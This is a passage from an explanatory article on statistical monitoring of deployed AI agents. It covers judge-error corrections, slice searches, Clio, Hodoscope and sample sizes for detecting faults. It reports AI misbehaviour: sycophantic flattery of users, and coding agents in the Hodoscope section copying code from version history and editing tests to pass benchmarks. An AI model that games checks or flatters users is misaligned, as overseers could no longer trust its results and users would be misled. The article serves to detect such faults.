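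Breaking the ratings down by user group would probably not have helped. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. Compared with participants given a more critical AI, those who read a sycophantic AI's answers or talked to it became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Controlling for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI barely changed the effects on their judgement. If the preference for flattery is equally widespread, the ratings would look good in every group. And if a model flattered users only when they asked about relationships, a breakdown by topic would show its highest ratings for relationship advice.

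It helps to measure the fault itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the prevalence of sycophancy in real traffic fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users, according to a preliminary measurement. These figures are also broken down by user group, but they measure an outcome that would have revealed the April fault.

### How a judge's errors create false gaps

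Measuring something like sycophancy on every conversation usually requires an LLM judge, and judges make mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of defective tasks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound tasks that it passes. If the true defect rate is *p*, the judge will on average report

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

In a slice of 2,000 tasks with a true defect rate of 5%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 90 of the 100 defective tasks and, by mistake, 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. The measured defect rate would be 9.25%, and more than half of the 185 flags would be false alarms. This judge overstates any defect rate below one third, because below that rate its false alarms outnumber the defects it misses.

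An error of this kind distorts comparisons mainly when it differs between slices. Suppose the judge's specificity is only 92% in one slice, perhaps because customers there write in a language it handles less well. It flags 152 sound tasks instead of 95, and the measured defect rate rises to 12.1%. If both slices have 2,000 tasks, the gap of 2.85 points is about 2.9 standard errors, although the agent did equally good work in both. A real rise in defects from 5% to 8%, with the judge unchanged, would produce a slightly lower measured rate of 11.8%.

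Judge errors can also conceal a fault. If the true defect rate in a slice is 8% but the judge catches only 60% of the defects there, the measured rate, including false alarms, is 9.4%, almost the same as for a healthy slice.

Checking the judge's overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. For example, CrowdStrike's human check of its judge covered less than one answer per prompt configuration on average, too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate on code for Tibet and code with no stated recipient.

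When the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from epidemiology:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first slice this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, or exactly 5%. An operator estimates the two error rates from tasks that the judge and experts have both graded, and could then reuse them for every slice. Lee and colleagues show that reuse is sound if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the work is correct. In the slice with 92% specificity they depend on something else, and the correction turns 12.1% into 8.4%. The false gap between the slices grows from 2.85 points to 3.4 because the formula divides it by 0.85, and a worse judge would make the divisor smaller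 and the gap larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in real data. Two judges graded how two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it about 12 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, because both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to slices of one agent's work.

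### Correcting each slice with a few expert labels

The remedy is to have experts grade a random sample of tasks within each slice. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines these labels with the judge's grades for the remaining tasks. Let *f* be the judge's grade and *Y* the expert's, each 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise, with *N* tasks graded only by the judge and *n* graded by both. The estimate is

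*p̂* = (mean of *f* over the *N* tasks) − (mean of *f* − *Y* over the *n* tasks).

The second term measures how far the judge overstates defects in that slice. Suppose the judge flags 12.1% of 1,800 tasks. In another 200 tasks, the judge flags 24 and experts find 10 defective, so the judge overstates the rate by 14 tasks in 200, or 7 percentage points. The corrected rate is 12.1% − 7%, or 5.1%. The 95% confidence interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*), where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

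This method needs no assumption about how the judge goes wrong, but with rare defects and a mediocre judge it can be less precise than the expert labels alone. The judge's false alarms among the 200 tasks add more noise than its grades on the other 1,800 remove. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight:

*p̂* = (mean of *Y* over the *n* tasks) + λ × (judge's rate on the *N* tasks − judge's rate on the *n* tasks).

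Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. Fiedler gives the best weight as roughly *p*(1 − *p*)(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / [*r*(1 − *r*)], where *r* is the judge's observed rate. This weight is 0.48 in the first slice and 0.37 in the slice with lower specificity. The table shows each method's average estimate and its standard error in percentage points, for 2,000 tasks with a true rate of 5%.

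| Method | Judge's specificity 95% | Judge's specificity 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 9.25% ± 0.6 | 12.1% ± 0.7 |
| Judge, corrected with the first slice's error rates | 5.0% ± 0.8 | 8.4% ± 0.9 |
| 200 expert labels alone | 5.0% ± 1.5 | 5.0% ± 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.0% ± 1.7 | 5.0% ± 2.1 |
| PPI++ | 5.0% ± 1.2 | 5.0% ± 1.3 |

The methods with the smallest standard errors give the wrong answer in the second slice. PPI++ removes the false gap, and in the first slice its 200 labels give about the same precision as 310 labels without a judge. But a real gap of 3 points between two such slices would be only about 1.7 standard errors, so 200 labels per slice are too few to detect it reliably. Even that many would require an operator with 200 slices to collect 40,000 labels a month.

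One way to reduce expert labelling is to have the judge grade everything, and have experts label tasks only in slices that stand out and in a few others for comparison. But a slice where the judge misses many defects won't stand out, so experts should also label some tasks in slices that look fine. Even then, the labels can't fully correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

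### When a new reviewer hides an improvement

All of these corrections treat the experts' judgments as correct, but experts also disagree with each other. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a checklist with nine categories such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. The researchers averaged the nine scores into one index.

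One reviewer, A, scored interviews in every batch, and worked alone until 21 May. Then a stricter reviewer, B, joined and took roughly half of each batch. On interviews from the same batches, B's scores on the index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews. A batch's average score therefore depended on who reviewed it:

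batch average = agent's reliability + Σ (reviewer's share of the batch × reviewer's leniency) + noise.

In the batch of 10 August, B scored 43% of the interviews, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. Between early May and that batch, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

To separate the two effects, Zhang and Esposito compared A and B within each batch, where both were scoring the same version of the agent, and subtracted the difference before comparing batches. The raw scores showed almost no trend, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted scores improved by 0.102 a month. After further smoothing, the total improvement from March to August was 0.53. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets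 about technical issues, which suggests improvement without relying on the reviewers. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the agent improved, though the mix of applicants changed over the same months and may explain part of the rise.

Reviewers can distort comparisons between slices in the same way. If reviewer B handled all the interviews in Portuguese, the agent would appear worse in Portuguese. Subtracting a single number for B's strictness wouldn't fully fix this, because B was much harsher than A on latency and only slightly harsher on conversation structure, but flagged fewer critical failures. Operators should assign reviewers at random within each slice and have some of them work across several slices. Similarly, a new version of an LLM judge should grade some of the same tasks as the old one before replacing it.

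The index also hid other problems. Around a software release in April, it rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 points. In a version that the firm was testing before release, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, although the checklist scores barely moved. Like the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off, the reviewers had noticed something that the formal measures didn't cover. An overall score that isn't tied to the checklist is easy to collect and can show that the checklist needs another item.

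### Whether variance is a better signal than the mean

Because averages can hide so much, an operator might instead monitor how much results vary. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* proposes this on the grounds that an agent with a good average but erratic results is a liability. The paper reports a test of the idea on an early-stage auditing system that processed 120 synthetic bundles of financial documents. The system ran twice on 100 of the bundles, once on a clean copy and once on a copy with a planted error, and once on each of the other 20, for a total of 220 runs.

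Neither variance nor anything else the monitors recorded separated the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. The system was treating every document as an invoice, which produced so many warnings that the planted errors made no visible difference. The paper recommends fixing such structural defects before looking for subtler mistakes.

The paper finds that variance differed between types of monitor. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.02 for a monitor that checked documents within a run and produced about 46 warnings every time, 0.00 for one that gave exactly one warning per run, and 1.25 for a pair that found something in 41% of runs. The 1.25 mostly reflects how often the pair fired, because any yes-or-no event that happens in 41% of runs has a coefficient of about 1.2. The paper interprets it as a sign of unpredictable behaviour. The monitor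 that gave exactly one warning per run had found a flaw in the simulator, which counted hidden system files as documents.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as defects, the variance within a slice is always *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate of the outcome, so it adds no information beyond that rate. Variation between repeated runs of the same task is more informative. A slice with a 5% defect rate might contain tasks that each fail one time in twenty, or a few tasks that fail every time, and repeating the tasks would show which.

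## Choosing the groups to compare

An operator with a trustworthy outcome measure still has to decide which groups to compare. They can name the groups in advance, such as each language or type of request, or search the records for groups where the agent does badly.

Slices named in advance are easier to work with because the operator can record the necessary features from the start, collect expert labels for each slice and compare the same slices every month. Anthropic does something similar in its economic research, where its model Claude answers the same questions about every conversation in a sample, including how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. But a fixed list covers only the faults somebody thought of. Few operators would think to record whether a prompt mentions Tibet, for example.

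A search can find slices that nobody thought of, but it examines so many that some will look bad by chance, so the operator needs stronger evidence for each one. It can also return slices that make no sense to a person. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) therefore defines an error slice as one whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are as coherent as possible. Most operators should probably monitor a short list of named slices regularly and use a search to suggest additions. They can then use fresh data to check whether the problem in each added slice is real.

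### How combinations multiply

Suppose an operator records ten yes-or-no features of each task, such as whether the request is in Portuguese, whether it concerns a refund and whether it has an attachment. Fixing all ten gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A slice can also ignore some features. For example, "refund requests in Portuguese" ignores eight of them. Each feature then has three settings (yes, no or ignored), which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities. One of these ignores every feature and so contains all the tasks, which leaves 59,048 slices.

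Most of these slices are very small. If every feature split 200,000 monthly tasks evenly and independently, a slice defined by all the features would contain about 195 tasks, while a slice defined by three would contain 25,000. Limiting slices to at most three features reduces the total to 1,160, with 20 defined by one feature, 180 by two and 960 by three.

It is tempting to stop at the 20 single-feature slices, but they can hide a large problem. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves black men and white women and rejects everyone else. In a population of 1,000 with 250 people in each of the four groups, it approves 250 of the 500 men, 250 of the 500 women, 250 of the 500 black people and 250 of the 500 white people. Every comparison by race or gender alone shows 50%, yet the classifier approves no black women and no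 white men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. An agent's defects could follow the same pattern:

| | Refunds | Other requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 5% |
| English | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | 5% |
| Both languages | 5% | 5% | 5% |

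Such exact cancellation would be unlikely to happen by chance in a live agent. It becomes more likely if developers adjust a system until its figures for each single feature look equal, because nothing then constrains the figures for combinations of features. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

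Dilution is probably a more common problem than cancellation. Suppose that 10% of tasks are in Portuguese, 20% are refund requests and half include a file, all independently, and that a fault raises the defect rate from 5% to 8% only where all three coincide. The fault causes 60 extra defects, and each broader slice mixes them with more healthy tasks:

| Slice | Tasks | Defect rate | Rise in standard errors |
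|---|---|---|---|
| With a file | 100,000 | 5.06% | 0.9 |
| Refunds | 40,000 | 5.15% | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 20,000 | 5.3% | 1.9 |
| Portuguese refunds | 4,000 | 6.5% | 4.4 |
| Portuguese refunds with a file | 2,000 | 8% | 6.2 |

None of the single-feature slices would stand out, but two features are enough to reveal the fault even though it depends on three.

The operator also can't examine every possible subset of tasks. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, if someone defines that group afterwards. Likewise, the slice "tasks that ended in a defect" has a defect rate of 100% by definition, which is useless to the operator. The operator should define slices with a limited family of simple rules, using features that don't depend on the outcome. Kearns and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Zhang and Neill because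 it searches all possible subgroups and so risks overfitting, which means finding patterns that exist only in one data set.

### Searching a table of features

When the features are in a table, a program can search the combinations level by level. *HiBug2* (2025), a tool for debugging models, gives pseudo-code for such a search. The operator first chooses a minimum number of tasks per slice and a maximum number of features. The search then goes as follows:

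1. Form every single-feature slice, and discard those below the minimum size.
2. Extend each remaining slice by one more feature, looking only through the tasks already in that slice.
3. Discard the new slices that are too small, and repeat until slices reach the maximum number of features.
4. Compute the outcome for each surviving slice and rank the slices by how far they are from the baseline.

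Discarding small slices early saves work without missing any slice that meets the minimum size, because adding a condition can never make a slice larger. If the minimum is 1,000 tasks and a slice has 900, the search can skip every slice formed by adding conditions to it.

A faster search might extend only slices that already look bad. In the gerrymandered table, this search would stop after the single-feature slices, because each has a defect rate of exactly 5%. In the second table, it would continue only if its threshold were low enough to include a slice 1.9 standard errors above the baseline. Discarding slices by size alone avoids this problem, but the search takes longer.

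Ranking slices by defect rate tends to put small ones with a few unlucky tasks near the top. Ranking them by how many standard errors their defect rates are above the baseline would instead put the faulty slice of 2,000 tasks near the top. Overlapping slices such as "Portuguese refunds" would rank close behind it, and the operator should treat them and the faulty slice as one finding.

*Divisi* (2025) presents an interactive tool for searching further after the first result. The paper reports that existing algorithms mostly run once, use a single criterion such as error rate, and compare each slice with the whole data set. Divisi lets an analyst start with a shallow search, combine several criteria and then search within one region of the data. An operator who had found the Portuguese refunds could search inside that slice and see defect rates of 8% with a file and 5% without.

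With many more features, even a level-by-level search becomes too slow. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a large and varied set of subgroups is as hard as a learning problem that no known algorithm always solves quickly. But ordinary machine learning often handles that problem well on real data, so it may also be a practical way to check subgroups. The team used simple regression to look for unfairly treated groups across 18 attributes in a data set about communities and crime. An operator could similarly train a simple model to predict defects from the features of each task, then examine the kinds of task where it predicts the most defects.

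### Grouping tasks by their text

Often the feature that matters is somewhere in the text of a request and not in any table. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic groups conversations by meaning:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in a sentence or two without personal details.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
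3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
4. A language model names each cluster after reading a sample of answers from inside it and some similar ones from outside.
5. The system groups the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

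The operator can then treat each cluster as a slice and calculate its defect rate. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Human reviewers judged 96% of its summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on synthetic conversations about harmful subjects.

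Anthropic has used these clusters to find errors in its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations flagged in each cluster with Claude's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with résumés and discussions of combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Probably no one would have listed Dungeons & Dragons in advance as a slice to monitor. Because the comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, it could miss any error that Claude and the classifiers shared.

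The question in the first step determines which faults the clusters can reveal. Clusters based on the topic of a request won't isolate a fault that depends on the user's writing style. Leading questions can produce false findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when the conversation was fine, and recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" option.

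Summaries can also reveal the outcome. One sample answer in Clio's instructions mentions that the AI refused the request. If an operator clustered such summaries and then compared refusal rates, some clusters would have high rates because the algorithm had grouped refusals together. Clustering only the user's request avoids this. For monthly comparisons, the operator should also keep the same cluster centres, since a new run of k-means can move tasks between clusters and change their defect rates even if the agent has not changed.

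### Comparing what agents do

All of these searches need a recorded outcome, and they fail if the outcome is wrong. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that instead compares the actions agents take in different groups and shows a human reviewer where the groups differ. The user names the groups, such as different models or kinds of task, but doesn't need to say what misbehaviour to look for.

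Hodoscope splits each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in two short lines that say what the agent did and the likely reason. The summaries leave out file and project names, so two agents searching different code for the same purpose get nearly identical descriptions. An embedding model turns the summaries into numbers, and a method called t-SNE arranges them on a flat map where similar actions tend to be close together.

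The tool then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, by replacing every point with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. At any location *x*, the density difference for one of *K* groups is

Δ(*x*) = (the group's density at *x*) − (the sum of the other groups' densities at *x*) / (*K* − 1).

A positive value means that the group takes this kind of action more often than the average of the other groups, and the map shows the area in red. The reviewer can click on points there to read the actions. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference. It then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight based on its density difference by its distance on the map from the nearest action already picked, picks the action with the highest score, and repeats. This keeps the reviewer from reading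 many examples of the same behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on 63,703 actions from three sets of coding benchmark runs. In one, they compared 15 models on Commit0, which removes code from existing software libraries and asks an agent to rewrite it. The map for the model MiniMax-M2.5 showed a distinctive cluster of actions that read the project's version history. The benchmark's creators had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell:

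| Model | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each model attempted only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight successes to three, and each of the others lost two. Losing two could easily be chance, and even the fall from eight to three is only about 2 standard errors. The actions are better evidence than the scores. About 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the history, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer do this. A breakdown of success rates would have made this agent look good, because the benchmark counted the copied code as success.

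The other two tests rediscovered known problems. The second compared GPT-5's attempts at ordinary coding tasks with its attempts at the impossible ones in ImpossibleBench, which an agent can pass only by cheating. This revealed several kinds of cheating, including editing the tests and writing code specifically to pass them. The third compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models on SWE-bench, and showed that iQuest-Coder-V1 was looking up future fixes in the version history. Each investigation took less than ten minutes of human review and at most 12 actions.

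To measure the saving in effort, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour:

| Test | Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

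The tool reduced the effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order, but comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, a version that favoured the target group's most common kinds of action did almost as well, presumably because misbehaviour was common there. Comparing groups seems to matter most when the fault is rare, although a fault that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

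The count is also accurate only if the reviewer recognises misbehaviour on sight. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking at the version history, it called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they described the exploit. A human reviewer could also miss the problem without such a description.

Zhong and colleagues say that the density difference is a visual guide, not a statistical test. It has no p-value, and some areas will be red whenever two groups differ, even by chance. Many real differences are harmless. For example, one model may just prefer a different way of debugging. An operator who finds a suspicious cluster should therefore define the behaviour precisely, count it in new data and test the difference between groups. An LLM judge could do the counting, but giving it examples from Hodoscope doesn't always help. Adding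 six examples to the instructions helped two older judges detect cheating, but it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate from 86% to 58% at the same rate of false alarms.

All of this evidence comes from benchmark runs, where different models attempt the same tasks or one model attempts closely related ones. Live customers bring different work, so a map comparing customers would show many differences in their requests. Cost could also limit live use. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so an operator running 200,000 tasks a month, with 20 actions each, would pay nearly $12,000. Cheaper models worked about as well in the tests, and processing only a sample of tasks would reduce the cost further.

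### Missing and sensitive attributes

When an operator doesn't know which users belong to a group, it can ask them. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, so it could compare men and women. But women made up only 12% of the sample, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

Operators can also infer the attribute from behaviour, but these inferences can be badly wrong. In Anthropic's survey, 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things, so an operator who guessed people's jobs from their tasks would miss most of the managers.

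Errors in the inferred labels usually shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose 10% of users belong to a group whose defect rate is 3 points higher than everyone else's. A classifier labels 80% of the group as members, but also labels 10% of the other users as members. Of every 1,000 users, it labels 80 members and 90 non-members, so only 47% of the labelled users belong to the group. About 2% of the unlabelled users also belong to it. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to defects, the measured gap is 3 × (0.47 − 0.02), or about 1.3 points.

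The mistakes may well be related to defects, though. A classifier that identifies non-native speakers by their awkward English will select those whose requests are hardest to understand, which could exaggerate the gap. Even so, a label inferred from text is sometimes more useful than the true attribute, because an agent can react only to the information it receives. If it does worse work when a request contains grammatical errors, the operator should compare requests with and without errors, whoever wrote them.

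Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, to keep small groups from identifying people. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an Anthropic study that used Clio, required at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. In 2026 Anthropic opened the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to three outside research institutions.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried to identify users from the results of these studies. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially.

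A minimum of 15 conversations loses an operator little useful information, because a slice that small has a standard error of 5.6 points at a 5% defect rate and could hardly reveal a fault. The minimum number of accounts matters more. A business client might send 2,000 tasks a month from a single account, which is enough for a comparison, but Clio would discard a cluster that contained only that client's work. The operator could then miss a coding agent that skipped tests for that client.

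Minimum sizes don't guarantee privacy either. If a report on 100 conversations rates frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29% but suppresses "high", readers can work out that one conversation was "high". *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that planted conversations could defeat Clio's protections. Anthropic considers this attack possible but extremely difficult in practice.

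For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Other operators could divide access in the same way, with coarse slices on the dashboard that most staff use and fine ones for a few investigators. The investigators could then check individual clients for faults, if each client has enough tasks.

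## How much data a comparison needs

Whether a client or any other slice has enough tasks depends mostly on the size of the fault that the operator wants to catch. Factories face the same question when they check whether a production line has started making more defective parts. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the institute's statistics handbook, gives the minimum number of items for comparing a defect rate with a known baseline:

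*N* = [(*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the baseline rate and *p*₁ is the rate the operator wants to detect. The number *a* is how many standard errors from the baseline a result must be before the test flags it. For a 5% test, which flags a healthy slice 5% of the time, *a* is 1.96. The number *b* sets the power, and is 0.84 for 80% power because an observed rate has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true rate.

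For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives about 480 tasks. At that size, a slice with a true rate of 5% has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the test flags any observed rate above about 7%. If the true rate is 8%, the standard error is 1.24 points. The 7% threshold is 0.84 standard errors below the true rate, so the observed rate exceeds it 80% of the time. Defects come in whole numbers, and a common correction for this adds 1/(*p*₁ − *p*₀), or 33 tasks.

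This test also flags unusually low rates, which is useful because an agent that cheats its checks can look unusually good. A test that flags only rises, like the one applied earlier to the large and small slices, needs about 380 tasks.

Smaller faults take far more data to detect, because *N* depends on the square of the difference. A rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,900 tasks. Rarer outcomes also take more data. A rise from 0.5% to 0.8% is the same in relative terms as one from 5% to 8%, but it takes about 5,000 tasks.

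An operator who tests 200 slices at once needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 200 raises *a* from 1.96 to 3.66, and detecting the rise to 8% then takes about 1,170 tasks per slice. If the operator split 200,000 monthly tasks evenly into 200 slices, each would have 1,000, and the test would catch the fault in about 71% of months.

The formula treats the baseline as exact. Comparing two slices of equal size takes about 1,060 tasks in each, because both rates are uncertain. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates the number of tasks needed to compare two rates. It can also estimate statistical power by simulation when the same items tend to be difficult for both models.

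### The smallest difference a slice can reveal

An operator usually can't choose how many tasks a slice receives, so it often makes more sense to fix *N* and solve the formula for the difference. The answer is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest real difference that the test will flag with the stated power. For a 5% baseline and 80% power, it shrinks slowly as slices grow:

| Tasks in the slice | Smallest detectable rise, 5% test | Smallest detectable rise, threshold for 200 slices |
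|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 4.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 500 | 2.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |

The formula underestimates the smallest detectable rise for very small slices. An exact calculation for 100 tasks gives 8.4 points with the 5% test, so the defect rate would have to more than double before the operator could expect to notice. For all 200,000 tasks together, the smallest detectable rise is 0.14 points, or about 270 extra defects, compared with the 60 in the earlier example.

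These figures help an operator decide in advance which slices are worth testing, and later interpret a test that found nothing. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, measured a 27.6-point effect from a change of wording in a comparison whose minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points. It concluded that an effect of that size could be neither shown nor ruled out. However, an observed difference can be smaller than the minimum detectable difference and still be significant, because the minimum is about 2.8 standard errors at 80% power, while the threshold for significance is 1.96. Once the results are in, a confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of rates consistent with the data.

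Low power also makes the faults that a test catches look larger than they are. The earlier test flags a monthly slice of 100 tasks if it has ten or more defects. If the true rate has risen from 5% to 8%, the flagged months average 11.4 defects, so a real rise of 3 points looks like one of 6.4. An operator who then fixed nothing would probably see the observed rate fall the next month and might think the problem had gone away.

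### Severe harms that haven't happened yet

An operator may have seen no cases of some harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. If a harm has probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule of three therefore puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at 3/*n* after *n* tasks with no observed cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups such as age groups.

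An agent that deletes no databases in a month of 200,000 tasks could still have a deletion rate as high as one in 67,000 tasks, or three a month on average. In a slice with 2,000 tasks a month, the rate could be as high as one in 667 after a month without deletions, which is also three a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would need 3 million tasks without a deletion, which would take 15 months for the whole workload and 125 years for the slice.

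Even these limits assume that the operator notices every case. If the monitoring catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*. The limits also assume that future tasks will resemble past ones, so a year with no detected cases is weak evidence of what the agent will do when it gets a new tool.

A clean record, meaning no harmful answers, is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for 520 harmful prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark. If a model's true rate of harm is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean record is only about 7% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean record is 77% as likely at the higher rate, so it hardly helps to decide between them, and a single harmful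 answer would be stronger evidence.

A test that safe and unsafe models would respond to differently can solve this problem with less data than collecting more of the same kind. In one of Kaur's illustrative calculations, a method of provoking harm works on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. One failed attempt with this method provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But a method that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however often it succeeds.

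*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a failure rate of one in a billion can produce many failures. It proposes importance sampling, where researchers draw outputs from a source that fails more often, then weight each output by how probable it was under the original model. This method can estimate rates far too low to observe directly, but researchers have to specify the failure first.

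Operators can multiply small failure probabilities together if the failures are independent. For example, if tests showed that an agent tries to delete a database less than once in 1,000 tasks, and that a safeguard independently fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the combined rate would be below one in a million. But the safeguard might fail on exactly the unusual tasks that confuse the agent, and the combined rate could then be higher. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that if failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the parts separately gives no better limit on the combined rate than testing the whole system.

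The rule of three covers one named harm at a time, but an agent may have many rare faults that nobody has named. A method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tasks. If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred once in 2,000 tasks, the chance is about 0.6%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit on this chance that stays valid when a developer checks it after every task. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than limits derived from Good and Turing's method. A developer can use it to judge when new kinds of failure have become rare, but the next new kind could still be catastrophic.

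### Why related tasks count for less

All of these calculations assume independent tasks, unlike the forty attempts at one broken file in the earlier example. The design effect measures how much information such repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

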